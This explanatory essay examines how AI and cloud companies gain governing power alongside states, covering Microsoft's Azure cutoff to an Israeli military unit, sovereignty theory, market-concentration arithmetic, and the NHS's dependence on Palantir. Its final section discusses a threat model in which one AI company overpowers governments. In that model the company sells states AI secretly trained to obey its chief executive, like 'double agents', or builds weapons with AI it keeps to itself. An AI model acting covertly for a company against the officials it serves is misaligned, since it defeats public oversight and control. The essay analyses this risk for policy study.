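# AI companies that govern alongside states: sovereignty, interoperability and entrenched power

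## What it means for a company to govern with AI

A few private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and own much of the computing equipment that runs them. Governments, armies and public services use these systems, and the companies decide who gets access, for what purposes, and when it ends. Some scholars see these companies as a new kind of ruler emerging alongside the state, while others see them as ordinary suppliers with unusually important customers.

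Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military in 2025 show how a company can use such terms to limit what a state does with its services. On 6 August the Guardian reported that an Israeli army unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud storage and computing service, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) replied that its standard terms of service prohibit this use, and hired a law firm to investigate. The review found evidence supporting the Guardian's report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that Microsoft had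 "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within the ministry.

Microsoft wrote the rule, chose the investigators, judged the evidence and cut off the service. Neither the officers who lost the service nor the Palestinians whose calls were stored on the servers had any part in writing the rule. Smith wrote in the same message that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers. He has a point, because the rule applied only to Microsoft's own machines. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the army commented. If the move went ahead, the surveillance may have continued on Amazon's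 servers.

A company can relate to a state in three ways, and the Microsoft case involves all of them. It may simply sell to the state, as it would to a bank. It may also perform a public function, a task usually done by or for the state, such as policing, defence, benefits, courts or money. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer gives an example from defence: when Russian hackers broke into US government agencies, Microsoft discovered them and cut them off before the National Security Agency or US Cyber Command did. Finally, a company governs a domain when it sets the rules there, decides disputes about them and enforces the decisions. Microsoft did all three in its dealings with the Israeli unit within Azure. A company or state that can govern a domain without another's consent is a power centre.

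A company that sells services to a government can gradually start to govern without any change in its contract. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) reports that Indonesia has moved its entire immigration service onto Amazon's cloud and that the Philippine police have done the same with licensing. Each government could choose among suppliers when it signed. Whether it still can five years later depends on how easily it can leave, and the cost of leaving can lock it in even when the terms get worse.

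Interoperability, the ability of systems from different makers to exchange data and act on each other's requests, makes it easier to leave a supplier. An agency can refuse a supplier's new rule if its records and software work equally well on a rival's cloud. When nobody can refuse, the rule starts to look like law. Entrenchment is a further condition, in which power lasts because those subject to it have lost the means to remove it. A company can be very powerful without being entrenched if customers can still leave or a legislature can still break it up.

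### Which parts of sovereignty a company can hold

Sovereignty is final authority over a territory or domain, and an actor can hold it in law without holding it in practice. The political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, separated four things that people mean by the word:

- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an independent territorial entity that can enter into agreements such as treaties.
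- Vattelian sovereignty, after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's internal affairs.
- Domestic sovereignty covers both the accepted structure of authority inside a state and the control that officials actually exercise there.
- Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the border, whether goods, money, people, ideas or disease.

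Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". Other states recognized Zaire in the 1990s even though its government lacked effective control at home. They also recognized the communist states of eastern Europe, although the Soviet Union intervened deeply in those countries' domestic institutions. Since states often have only some of these goods, we can ask which ones a company might acquire.

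Legal recognition as a sovereign is out of reach for companies. Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017 and the EU's diplomatic service opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2022, as EUIdeas' *Between retreat and return* notes, but sending an envoy to a company does not give it the standing to sign treaties. People who want private sovereignty seem to understand this difference. The entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan coined the term "network-state" for a community that technologists would found and govern, and his definition, which Atal and colleagues quote, includes "diplomatic recognition from pre-existing states".

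A company cannot shut out external authority, because it exists under some state's law and keeps its staff and servers on some state's land. But it can be the outside authority that another state fails to shut out. Krasner's examples of breached autonomy include the bondholders' committees that regulated financial activities in some Balkan states in the nineteenth century. Krasner counts such breaches even when rulers agree to the outsider's role. A ministry that accepts a foreign supplier's terms of service has agreed to something similar, on a smaller scale.

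Domestic sovereignty combines control with an authority that the people under it accept as legitimate. A company can have nearly total control inside its own systems, where it can read the logs, suspend accounts and change the software overnight. But it lacks legitimate authority, because users agree to terms of service without electing anyone. Atal and colleagues recount that when Nevada's governor proposed in 2021 to let technology companies with enough land and money levy taxes and set up courts, the backlash was instant and the governor soon backed down.

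AI companies come closest to holding the powers of a state when they control cross-border flows. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to 12 US technology companies and 40 other organisations it chose. Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil* reports that several European government bodies indicated they had only fragmentary access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. Anthropic, a private company, was therefore deciding which countries could examine a capability that affected their security.

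Two months later the US government took over that decision. On 12 June it directed Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) reports. The company disputed the reasoning but complied. It had held real control over a cross-border flow only while its home government (the state whose law and force it is directly subject to) did not intervene.

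### The technopolar thesis

In a 2021 essay, "The Technopolar Moment", Bremmer argued that technology companies are a new kind of sovereign. In a technopolar order, they hold the kind of power in their own domains that was once reserved for states. His main example was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. By his account, Congress and the courts took no immediate action, while companies acted on their own initiative. Facebook and Twitter removed a sitting president from their platforms, payment companies dropped him, and Amazon, Apple and Google banned Parler, a social network that rioters had used.

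Bremmer argues that technology companies built digital space and write its rules, so their power grows as economic, civic and private life moves there, even if they do nothing new. He thinks they differ in kind from older corporate giants such as the East India Company, which worked in physical space and through governments that stayed at least nominally in charge. He also sorts companies by what they want: "globalists" seek open markets and want states to leave them alone, "nationalists" serve their home state, and "techno-utopians" hope the state will fade and that they will take over its duties.

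Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) extended this to AI in *The AI power paradox*. They wrote that a handful of companies control what AI models can do and who can use them, how and where, except in China, which had tied its technology companies closely to the state. They also argued that only these companies understand (mostly) what they are making, and that AI moves too fast for regulators, who needed a decade or more to write European rules for earlier digital technologies. They proposed bringing AI companies into international summits and having them sign any agreement alongside states. Suleyman was then running an AI developer, Inflection AI, so he was in effect proposing a seat for companies like his own. That does not refute the argument, but it is a reason to check its premises carefully.

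Bremmer and Suleyman predicted that for the next few years a few private businesses would largely determine AI's path "regardless of what policymakers in Brussels or Washington do". That premise has held up better for Brussels than for Washington, where the directive of June 2026 shows the government doing a good deal to influence AI.

Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of international relations, had answered the original thesis within weeks. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reprints passages in which he argues that companies depend on privileges, such as limited liability and legal personhood, that governments grant and can withdraw. The Chinese manufacturer Huawei lost its supply of chips because a government blocked the sales. States control the legitimate use of force. Walt adds that people turn to the government in an emergency rather than to the head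 of Apple.

Walt is right that the state would win an open fight with a company, at least where the state is strong and the company is at home. Bremmer more or less grants this, since he points out that data centres, money and people sit in territories that states control. They still disagree about whether states will use that control, and the answer may differ between countries. The US government can order an American developer to stop, but an Indonesian government that runs its immigration service on an American cloud has far fewer ways to make the provider comply, despite having the same legal sovereignty. Emergencies can also support Bremmer's case as well as Walt's. When Russian forces invaded Ukraine in 2022, Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept the country online by satellite.

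### Four ways the two sides change each other's power

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) define power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. They don't assume, as both camps tend to, that one side's gain is the other's loss. They sort dealings between states and companies by which side acts and whether the other's power rises or falls. For each combination, they list political, economic and technical mechanisms and work through one case.

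| Who acts, and to what effect | Some of the mechanisms | Case in Singh and Reuel |
|---|---|---|
| Company weakens state | Threatening to relocate; keeping model details secret; outpacing regulators | Meta's platforms, which Russia used to interfere in the 2016 US election |
| State weakens company | Fines, audits, export controls, limits on energy or chips | The EU's digital laws, with fines of up to 6% of annual turnover |
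| Company strengthens state | Surveillance tools, military systems, better public services | DeepSeek, whose models China has built into government services and surveillance |
| State strengthens company | Subsidies, lighter rules, priority access to chips and energy | US deregulation under President Trump and the planned $500 billion Stargate data-centre programme |

The table is most useful for showing how quickly a single relationship can move from one row to another. Microsoft strengthened the Israeli state while it stored the unit's recordings on Azure, and weakened it on the day it cut the service. Providing that service had given Microsoft the leverage it later used. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that their framework records immediate effects but leaves out the dependence that help can create over time.

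The Meta case is the weakest of the four. Russia interfered using Meta's platforms. The same platforms carried dissent inside Russia until the Russian government banned them in 2022, so the label "company weakens state" describes an effect on two rival states and reveals little about Meta's aims. The paper acknowledges that it cannot establish intent. It also has no numerical measure of power, so it cannot determine whether a state that gains surveillance tools but loses independence from their supplier has gained power overall.

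### Measuring concentration

Economists do have a number for one part of the problem. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures how far a market has fallen into a few hands. Take each company's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a single company scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. Squaring gives large companies more weight than their market share alone would. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

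Atal and colleagues put Amazon's share of the world cloud computing market at 30%, and the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 63%. If, for illustration, Microsoft has 20%, Google has 13%, and 37 small companies have 1% each, the index is 900 + 400 + 169 + 37 = 1,506, which is below the American threshold. If the three leaders merged, it would rise to 63² + 37 = 4,006.

A score of 1,506 sounds reassuring, but the index describes the market as a whole. A customer that cannot leave its provider faces a monopoly, however competitive that market is. The Indonesian immigration service, for example, uses Amazon, so it would not be reassured that Amazon holds only 30% of the market.

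The index for one market also doesn't measure control of an input that every firm in that market needs. Suppose ten AI developers each have 10% of the market. Their index is 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a regulator who looked only at developers would see healthy competition. But if all ten rent their computing power from one supplier, the index in the market for computing power is 10,000, and that supplier can raise the price for all ten, favour one of them, or cut any of them off. An analyst would catch this only by measuring the market for computing power too. Real supply chains have many layers (chips, the machines that make chips, electricity, cloud services, models), and any of them can contain a bottleneck.

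Market shares don't reflect some kinds of power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists five kinds that AI can shift: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. Sales figures measure some of a company's economic power, but almost none of its influence over what people know or which decisions officials delegate to machines.

### Three outcomes that people confuse

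Talk of companies "taking over" can refer to at least three different arrangements, and the concentration index shows how easily one passes for another.

One company might pull so far ahead of its rivals in every area that customers and governments have no alternative. In that case the index rises towards 10,000, as it is designed to.

Several companies might instead each control a separate domain, such as military systems, health records or payments. If there were five equally large domains, each controlled entirely by a different company, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the AI industry as a whole would be 5 × 20² = 2,000, only a little over the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Within each domain it would be 10,000, because customers would have only one supplier.

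A state might also rule through companies. Ten developers could share a market evenly, with a concentration index of 1,000, while all taking orders from the same ministry. China is the usual example. Singh and Reuel describe how DeepSeek's models must stay aligned with "core socialist values" and feed data to the security services. The number of companies hardly matters in such a system, because one power centre sits above them all.

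In the reverse of the last arrangement, a few company owners rule through the state, and from outside the two can look alike. Bremmer returned to his thesis in 2025 in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, and thought the United States was heading that way. He warned of a fusion of state and technology power, and pointed to Musk's sweeping authority over federal agencies at the time, which proved brief. Atal and colleagues, writing at the end of the same year, include essays in which technology owners seize the state's computer systems and others in which the state conscripts technology companies into its rivalry with China. One way to tell the two arrangements apart is to ask who can dismiss whom. Musk left and the government remained, which favours the view that the state is in control, though one departure is weak evidence about a whole system.

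The arrangements also differ in what could undo them. A competition authority might break up a dominant company, if it acts while it still can. Interoperability would weaken companies that each control a separate domain, because their customers could switch. It would do little for people whose state rules through companies, since they would be subject to the same ministry's orders whichever supplier they chose.

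## How public services come to depend on a company's AI

England's National Health Service (NHS) runs a national data platform on software from Palantir, a US company that makes tools for combining and analysing large sets of records. In November 2026 ministers announced that the contract would end in March 2029, although they had the right to end it two years earlier. The steps that led to that decision are unusually well documented, and other public bodies could easily repeat them.

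Hospitals keep their records in systems that often cannot exchange data, so a clinician scheduling an operation may have to search several of them to find out what the patient needs and which theatre is free. Powell (2026), in *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, describes how the platform sits on top of these systems and lets staff see their data in one place. Hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, use it to manage waiting lists, plan operations and discharge patients.

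### From a £1 trial to a national platform

In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, Palantir offered the NHS its software for £1 to help plan supplies of protective equipment and vaccines, according to Digital Health. A contract worth about £1 million followed in July, and in December the NHS extended it to two years and £23 million. It is hard to compare suppliers during an emergency, and by the end of this one NHS planners had spent almost three years working with one company's product.

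NHS England, which runs the service nationally, then planned a competition for a permanent platform. To keep the pandemic tools working in the meantime, it signed another one-year contract with Palantir in June 2023, for just under £25 million. UKAuthority's *NHS England awards new contract to Palantir* reports that the money was for a "smooth transition and exit service". Palantir's consortium won the competition that November, so the NHS had paid Palantir to help it move from one Palantir platform to another. Oracle and IBM also bid, but Digital Health's *NHS England awards £330m Federated Data Platform contract to Palantir* (2023) notes that many observers had expected Palantir to win all along.

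The new contract can run for seven years. Its £330 million value is a forecast, because NHS England pays for services as it uses them, according to the official notice copied in UK Spending's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2024).

Integration with hospitals' own work came next. In its 2023 tender notice, NHS England said it was "not mandating use" and that local trusts could decide. By April 2026, a health minister was telling Parliament that all providers were expected to join and start using the core products by 2028/29 (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2026). Hospitals have been slower to adopt the platform than ministers hoped. By June 2026, 139 trusts were "live" on it, but 52 of them had not used any of its applications, according to a health department official cited in The Week's *Palantir's controversial NHS contract*.

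There is less evidence about the loss of in-house staff who could do the work. Stotles' *Palantir NHS contract* reports that MPs have warned the subscription could leave the NHS with no lasting software, intellectual property or internal capability when it ends. That warning is about the future, and isn't evidence of how many analysts have left or changed jobs. The concern is still reasonable, because an agency that rents a finished tool has little reason to keep people who could build one, and after a few years its remaining staff may only know how to do the work with the supplier's software.

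In the last step, officials make decisions that rest on settings only the supplier can change. The government denies that the NHS has reached this stage. A health minister, Baroness Merron, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that Palantir acts strictly on NHS England's instructions and neither owns nor controls NHS data, according to Parallel Parliament. A trust can decide who sees its records, but Palantir still runs the software and can change parts of it that the trust can't.

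### What a supplier can charge a customer who would struggle to leave

Suppose that leaving a supplier costs a single sum, S. It covers moving the data, rebuilding links to other systems, retraining staff and running the old and new systems side by side for a while. A rival offers an equally good service for p a year, and the present supplier charges p + m. Over T years, staying costs T(p + m) and leaving costs S + Tp. The customer saves money by leaving only if

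T(p + m) > S + Tp, which simplifies to m > S/T.

The current supplier can therefore charge up to S/T a year more than its rival. If leaving costs £30 million and the customer looks five years ahead, S/T is £6 million a year. If the rival charges £20 million a year, the current supplier can charge £26 million, and the customer pays £130 million over five years whether it stays or leaves.

The premium a customer will tolerate depends heavily on how soon it must recover the cost of moving. A finance director who must recover it within two years would put up with a premium of £15 million a year. Discounting also raises the premium, because the customer pays for the move now and saves later. At 5% a year, £6 million becomes about £6.9 million. A rival can lower the premium by paying part of the cost of moving.

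S tends to grow as more hospitals join and staff build more of their work around the product. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to offer low opening prices, whatever their other motives. The buyer does not necessarily lose money overall. If several bidders each expect to earn an extra £30 million later, competition may force them to give up most of it through lower opening prices. But this requires real competition at the start, which was harder to arrange when the NHS first took on Palantir during a pandemic.

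The £25 million transition contract from 2023 gives a very rough idea of the cost of moving. Spread over five years, it comes to £5 million a year, about a tenth of what the NHS would pay annually for the new platform if spending reached the full £330 million. But much of the £25 million probably paid for keeping services running, so moving at that point may have cost less.

### Why control over behaviour may matter more than price

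A customer that will accept paying an extra £6 million a year will also accept any change it dislikes less. The supplier might slow its support, forbid some uses of the product, or change how the software orders a waiting list.

A change in how an AI system sets priorities is harder to notice than a higher bill. Suppose a hospital's scheduling tool ranks patients partly by how long their operations will take, and an update gives short operations more priority. The hospital treats more people each week, so its figures improve. Patients who need long operations wait longer, though no doctor or official decided that they should.

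An overcharge comes out of the agency's budget, so someone at the agency has a reason to complain. But a patient who slips down the list because of an update isn't a party to the contract, and the hospital may even count the update as an improvement.

NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* (2023) offers some protection through its schedules on audit rights, change control, service continuity and exit. To use these well, NHS England needs staff who can test an update and work out how it would affect patients. Without such staff, officials may approve a change they don't understand.

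### The NHS's right to leave in 2027

On paper, the NHS could end its contract with Palantir. The first term ran for three years from March 2024, with options to extend, and NHS England had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if it wanted to stop. NHS England's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* lists further safeguards: a right to take control of the service in an extreme event, exit planning, and technical standards meant to make the services portable. Gloucestershire Hospitals' *NHS Federated Data Platform* adds that NHS England has rights to get its data out.

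Two parliamentary committees urged the government to stop using Palantir. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for an in-house replacement or a British supplier (*MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). It also wanted a fully costed exit plan by the end of the year, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. Palantir's UK head, Louis Mosley, had already said that ending the contract early would "harm patient care", as Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026) reports. Ministers also judged removal "too disruptive", according to a Financial Times report cited by The Week.

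On 16 November the health minister James Frith told Parliament that Palantir would stay until March 2029. The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* reports that a new procurement would start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid.

That timetable is tight. An 18-month procurement that starts between July and December 2027 will finish between January and June 2029. Even the earliest start leaves about three months to move every hospital to a new system, and a procurement that starts in October or later would run past the end of the contract. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) reports that the NHS plans to begin transition work in January 2027, which may help. But if the government keeps to its earlier plan, the last trusts will join Palantir's platform in the same financial year that the NHS is supposed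 to leave it.

The extra two years may not have been necessary either. The newsletter writer europeanpowell reports in *One end date is not an exit* that Foxglove, a campaign group opposed to the deal, says the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. If Foxglove is right, ministers could have given notice for March 2027 and still kept the service running until March 2029.

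It is also unclear how much the NHS would have lost. NHS England credits Palantir's discharge tool with a 15% fall in delayed discharges, but the Health Foundation, a think tank, found no noticeable improvement in hospitals with the tool compared with those without it. In July 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation said NHS England did not have enough evidence that the platform had caused the improvements it claimed. The Week reports all three findings and says the National Audit Office will publish its own review this winter. A government infrastructure authority now puts the programme's lifetime cost at £1.1 billion and its benefits at £808 million, according to TechRadar's *Will replacing Palantir solve the NHS’s fragmented governance problem?*.

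The low usage figures cast doubt on the claim that removal would be too disruptive. Removal should disrupt very little at the 52 live trusts that used none of the applications. Ministers could reasonably worry about the other 87, which may depend heavily on the applications. An exit plan that treated the two groups differently would have tested the claim better than a single decision for the whole country.

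### Defence and the electricity grid

Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £240.6 million agreement with Palantir on 30 December 2025. It runs until March 2029 and is worth more than three times as much as the previous agreement, europeanpowell reports. The ministry awarded it without a competition, relying on a legal exemption for cases where competition is absent "for technical reasons".

An electricity grid operator used the same exemption, reportedly saying that its critical processes now relied too heavily on Palantir for it to invite competing bids. If so, its past choice of supplier had become its legal reason for not considering another. This is a worse position than the S/T calculation describes, because a customer that invites no bids doesn't learn what a rival would charge.

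The NHS and defence contracts end in the same month. The government could bargain over both together, but it might also have to manage two very large replacements at once.

Some public bodies have stopped using Palantir's software. The housing ministry replaced it and says it saved millions, five police forces in the East Midlands ended a trial, and in 2024 the Cabinet Office dropped a tool for tracking flows across the border. europeanpowell, a critic of the company, also lists these exits, which makes the accounts of them more credible. The police forces, at least, left at the trial stage, when S is usually small.

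### Who holds the layers underneath

Palantir's product is an application, and applications depend on several other layers. Narechania and Sitaraman give ChatGPT as an example in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI built ChatGPT on its model GPT-4, which runs in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made.

The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the industry, named the main AI model companies in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. The best figures on the cloud market come from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, which published the summary of its *Cloud services market investigation* in July 2025.

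| Layer | Who holds it | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for AI graphics chips; TSMC makes them; only ASML sells the machines needed for the smallest chips | Estimates from before 2025, in Narechania and Sitaraman |
| Cloud infrastructure | Microsoft and Amazon have 30–40% each, Google 5–10% | UK and European Economic Area, 2024, published by the CMA in 2025 |
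| Models | Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic | 2025, AI Now Institute |
| Applications | Many companies, with new ones appearing constantly | Narechania and Sitaraman |

Competition looks healthiest in the layer the public sees, but the chip market is highly concentrated. Even at the low estimate of 80%, Nvidia's share alone gives that market a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 80² = 6,400, more than three times the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

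The layers also overlap. Microsoft backs OpenAI, while Amazon and Google back Anthropic, so an agency that switches between the two developers' models still buys from a company backed by one of the three big cloud providers.

### What the UK's cloud investigation found

The CMA concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. It gives market shares for cloud infrastructure (rented processing, storage and networking) as ranges. Even at the bottom of those ranges, the market is highly concentrated by the American standard, because two companies with at least 30% each contribute at least 1,800 to the concentration index and Google's 5% or more adds at least 25.

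Fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year. Many told the CMA that providers offered quality and innovation, so they may stay because they are satisfied. But the CMA also found that Microsoft and Amazon had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, which we would expect if customers found it hard to leave.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) identified two main kinds of barrier to switching cloud providers. Providers charged egress fees, which customers pay to transfer data out, and these most affected customers with a lot of stored data. Providers also build their services differently, so a customer's staff must learn new skills and rebuild software before they can move. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. The CMA calculated that if prices were on average 5% above those in a well-functioning market, customers would be overpaying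 by about £500 million a year.

Few customers yet chose a cloud provider for its AI in 2025, though the CMA expected that more would. It also found that Microsoft's licensing made some of its software more expensive or less useful on rivals' clouds, so a customer's dependence on that software could influence its choice of cloud provider.

The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose specific rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted non-binding commitments from both companies, according to Tech Policy Press's *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. The CMA reported that by October both had removed data transfer fees for customers who switch and had begun connecting their data centres with Google's.

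These changes reduce S but do not remove the technical work. *Business software and cloud services* (CMA, 2026) records that in November the CMA began gathering evidence on two remaining obstacles: the systems that control which users can access what, and Kubernetes, a widely used tool for running applications on many machines. Legal duties to ease switching, where they exist, may go further than voluntary steps.

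The CMA has also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, which around 20 million people in Britain use each month. It wants to examine whether other companies' AI tools can compete fairly with Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Microsoft disputes the finding and says its products are open and work alongside those of competitors, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. The CMA must decide by February 2027.

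### Whether to regulate the suppliers or manage the contracts

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to regulate the structure of the AI industry before harm occurs. They reject the common view that AI moves too fast to regulate, because the layers of the industry and the companies that dominate them have been fairly stable even as models and applications change quickly. Waiting gives those companies time to entrench themselves. Because ordinary antitrust cases take years and deal with one company's conduct at a time, Narechania and Sitaraman would rather borrow rules from railway and utility law. These rules would require companies to serve all customers on equal terms, stop them from competing with customers who depend on them, and in some cases limit their prices. They also propose that governments offer some services themselves.

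They doubt that open-weight models would solve the problem, because an agency that downloads a model for free still depends on whoever supplies the chips and, usually, the cloud service to run it. This argument is good for the lower layers but less convincing for applications, where a free model can give an agency a real alternative to its present supplier.

The AI Now Institute goes further, arguing that public bodies too often accept AI that doesn't work, and that these systems give the organisations using them more power over the people they make decisions about. One of its examples is New York's MyCity programme, which cost the city millions of dollars and, in the institute's view, brought no tangible benefits. If the institute is right, a second supplier wouldn't help much, because officials could still use either company's system to make bad decisions about people who have no way to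 object.

Defenders of outsourcing can reply that the state has a poor record of running large technology projects. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) criticises Palantir but also lists several ambitious government schemes that overspent or under-delivered, including an earlier national NHS computer programme. Old and insecure systems remain common across the public sector. A security executive at a software company argues in TechRadar that a British replacement for Palantir would face the same ageing hospital systems and divided responsibilities.

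Outsourcing also gives governments a choice of suppliers. The law firm Steptoe stresses in *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* that no single company monopolises the cloud. Civil Service World's *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* criticises Palantir's position but acknowledges that the company is one of several that could do the work. Even so, a locked-in customer can pay more than a new one.

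The case for outsourcing is strongest for small or recent deployments, because public bodies have managed to end some of these. It is weaker for the NHS platform, where ministers had the right to leave and several possible suppliers but decided that leaving would be too disruptive. Better contract management could change that. The public sector spends over £26 billion a year on digital technology, which should give it considerable bargaining power, but a senior official told the committee that there is "serious fragmentation" in this spending. MPs have proposed compulsory new competitions and open standards, and Frith wants interoperability and common standards in the next NHS contract, according to UA.News' *Britain extends Palantir’s NHS contract until 2029*. These measures would make it cheaper to leave the next supplier, provided the NHS also keeps enough skilled staff to carry out the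 move.

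## Whether one AI company could outgrow its rivals and its government

The NHS would find it hard to leave Palantir, but other companies sell similar software. A government would have far less choice if one company's AI were so much better than everyone else's that nothing could replace it. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that this could happen even to the United States. Her argument has four premises:

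1. Defence against AI needs AI. Police need cars to catch criminals in cars. In the same way, defenders will need AI to find software flaws before attackers do, to catch automated fraud and to stop armed drones.
2. AI speeds up AI research. Better models help researchers build still better ones, so progress quickens.
3. A lead of months becomes a large lead in capability. The top companies are now within a few months of each other, but once AI does most of the research, a few months could bring far more progress than they do today.
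4. The state comes to rely on the leader. If no other system can defend against the leading company's AI, the police and the armed forces have to use that company's AI too.

Cotra then describes two ways the company could overpower the state. It might sell the government an AI trained to obey the company's chief executive, which would be like staffing the government with double agents. Or it might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. In both cases the AI does what the company wants, so the argument doesn't depend on AI turning against its makers.

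### How three months could become a large lead

If capability doubles every D months, a company with a lead of L months is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival. With a three-month lead, it is 2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19 times as capable if capability doubles once a year, and 2^3 = 8 times as capable if it doubles every month.

The factor of 8 assumes that the follower enters the fast period three months after the leader. If both companies instead switch from yearly to monthly doubling on the same day, the leader is still only 1.19 times ahead, and the follower covers that distance in about a week at the new pace. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on whether the leader's AI speeds up only the leader's research. If rivals can buy the same AI for their own research, everyone speeds up at nearly the same time. This is one reason to take seriously Cotra's proposal that companies should have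 to sell any model they use internally.

A simple growth model shows when a lead widens without any outside help. Let A be the level of a company's AI technology, and let

dA/dt = kA^(1+b)

Here k sets the overall pace, and b sets how strongly existing AI helps or hinders further progress. Dividing by A gives the company's growth rate, kA^b. If the leader has A₁ and the follower has A₂, the ratio between them grows at the rate

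k(A₁^b − A₂^b)

Because A₁ is the larger number, the bracket is positive and the ratio grows if b is above 0. If b is 0, both terms equal 1 and the ratio stays constant. If b is below 0, the larger number gives the smaller term, so the ratio shrinks and the follower catches up. In the examples below, the leader starts with 1.19 times the follower's technology, and the follower starts at a pace that would double its technology in a year.

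| b | Ratio at the start | After 12 months | After 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 2.1 | 6.0 |

With b = 1, the leader's technology becomes infinite after about 14 and a half months. No real technology can do that, so b would have to fall at some point, and the leader's final advantage depends on how far its technology advances before then.

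The model also leaves out what companies learn from each other. In practice, they hire each other's staff, read the same papers and study each other's products, so a follower can catch up even when b is positive. Copying might become harder if AI did the research, because fewer people would know the methods and could leak them or take them to a rival.

### From better software to more factories

Two studies from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, examine what might follow if AI research did speed up this much. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster than humans'. Each year,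 developers were using about 4.5 times as much computing power to train their largest models, needed about a third as much for the same result, and gained perhaps another factor of three from improvements after the main training. Together, these multiply effective computing power by roughly 40 each year (4.5 × 3 × 3). MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and software to speed up most, and fields with slow experiments, such as drug development, to speed up least.

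Weapons and industry need metal, electricity and machines as well as ideas. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a leader in AI could turn its advantage into most of the world's economic output. His basic growth curve is the b = 1 case from the table above. He then raises several objections that weaken the conclusion. Countries that trade can grow as one bloc, so a country would need more than half of world output before it could leave the others behind. The United States has about a quarter. Countries that are behind can also copy what the leader invents. Davidson finds this objection the most convincing, because a government could prevent copying only by stopping its own companies from selling abroad.

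At the end of the essay, he considers a single company that would first buy up most of the world's AI chips while it was ahead, giving it nearly all the useful AI labour. It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before its rivals caught up. That capital is worth about $400 trillion, so even spending $1 trillion a year would not buy enough of it in time. The company would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion worth of these machines and their value doubled every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion worth ($1 trillion × 2^9).

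Davidson doubts that doubling would be so fast. He estimated that just after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the work people do), doubling would take about a year. At that rate, $1 trillion would become only $1.7 trillion in nine months, less than half a percent of the world's total. The company would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. In a later note, he made the scenario more plausible by starting it from much stronger AI.

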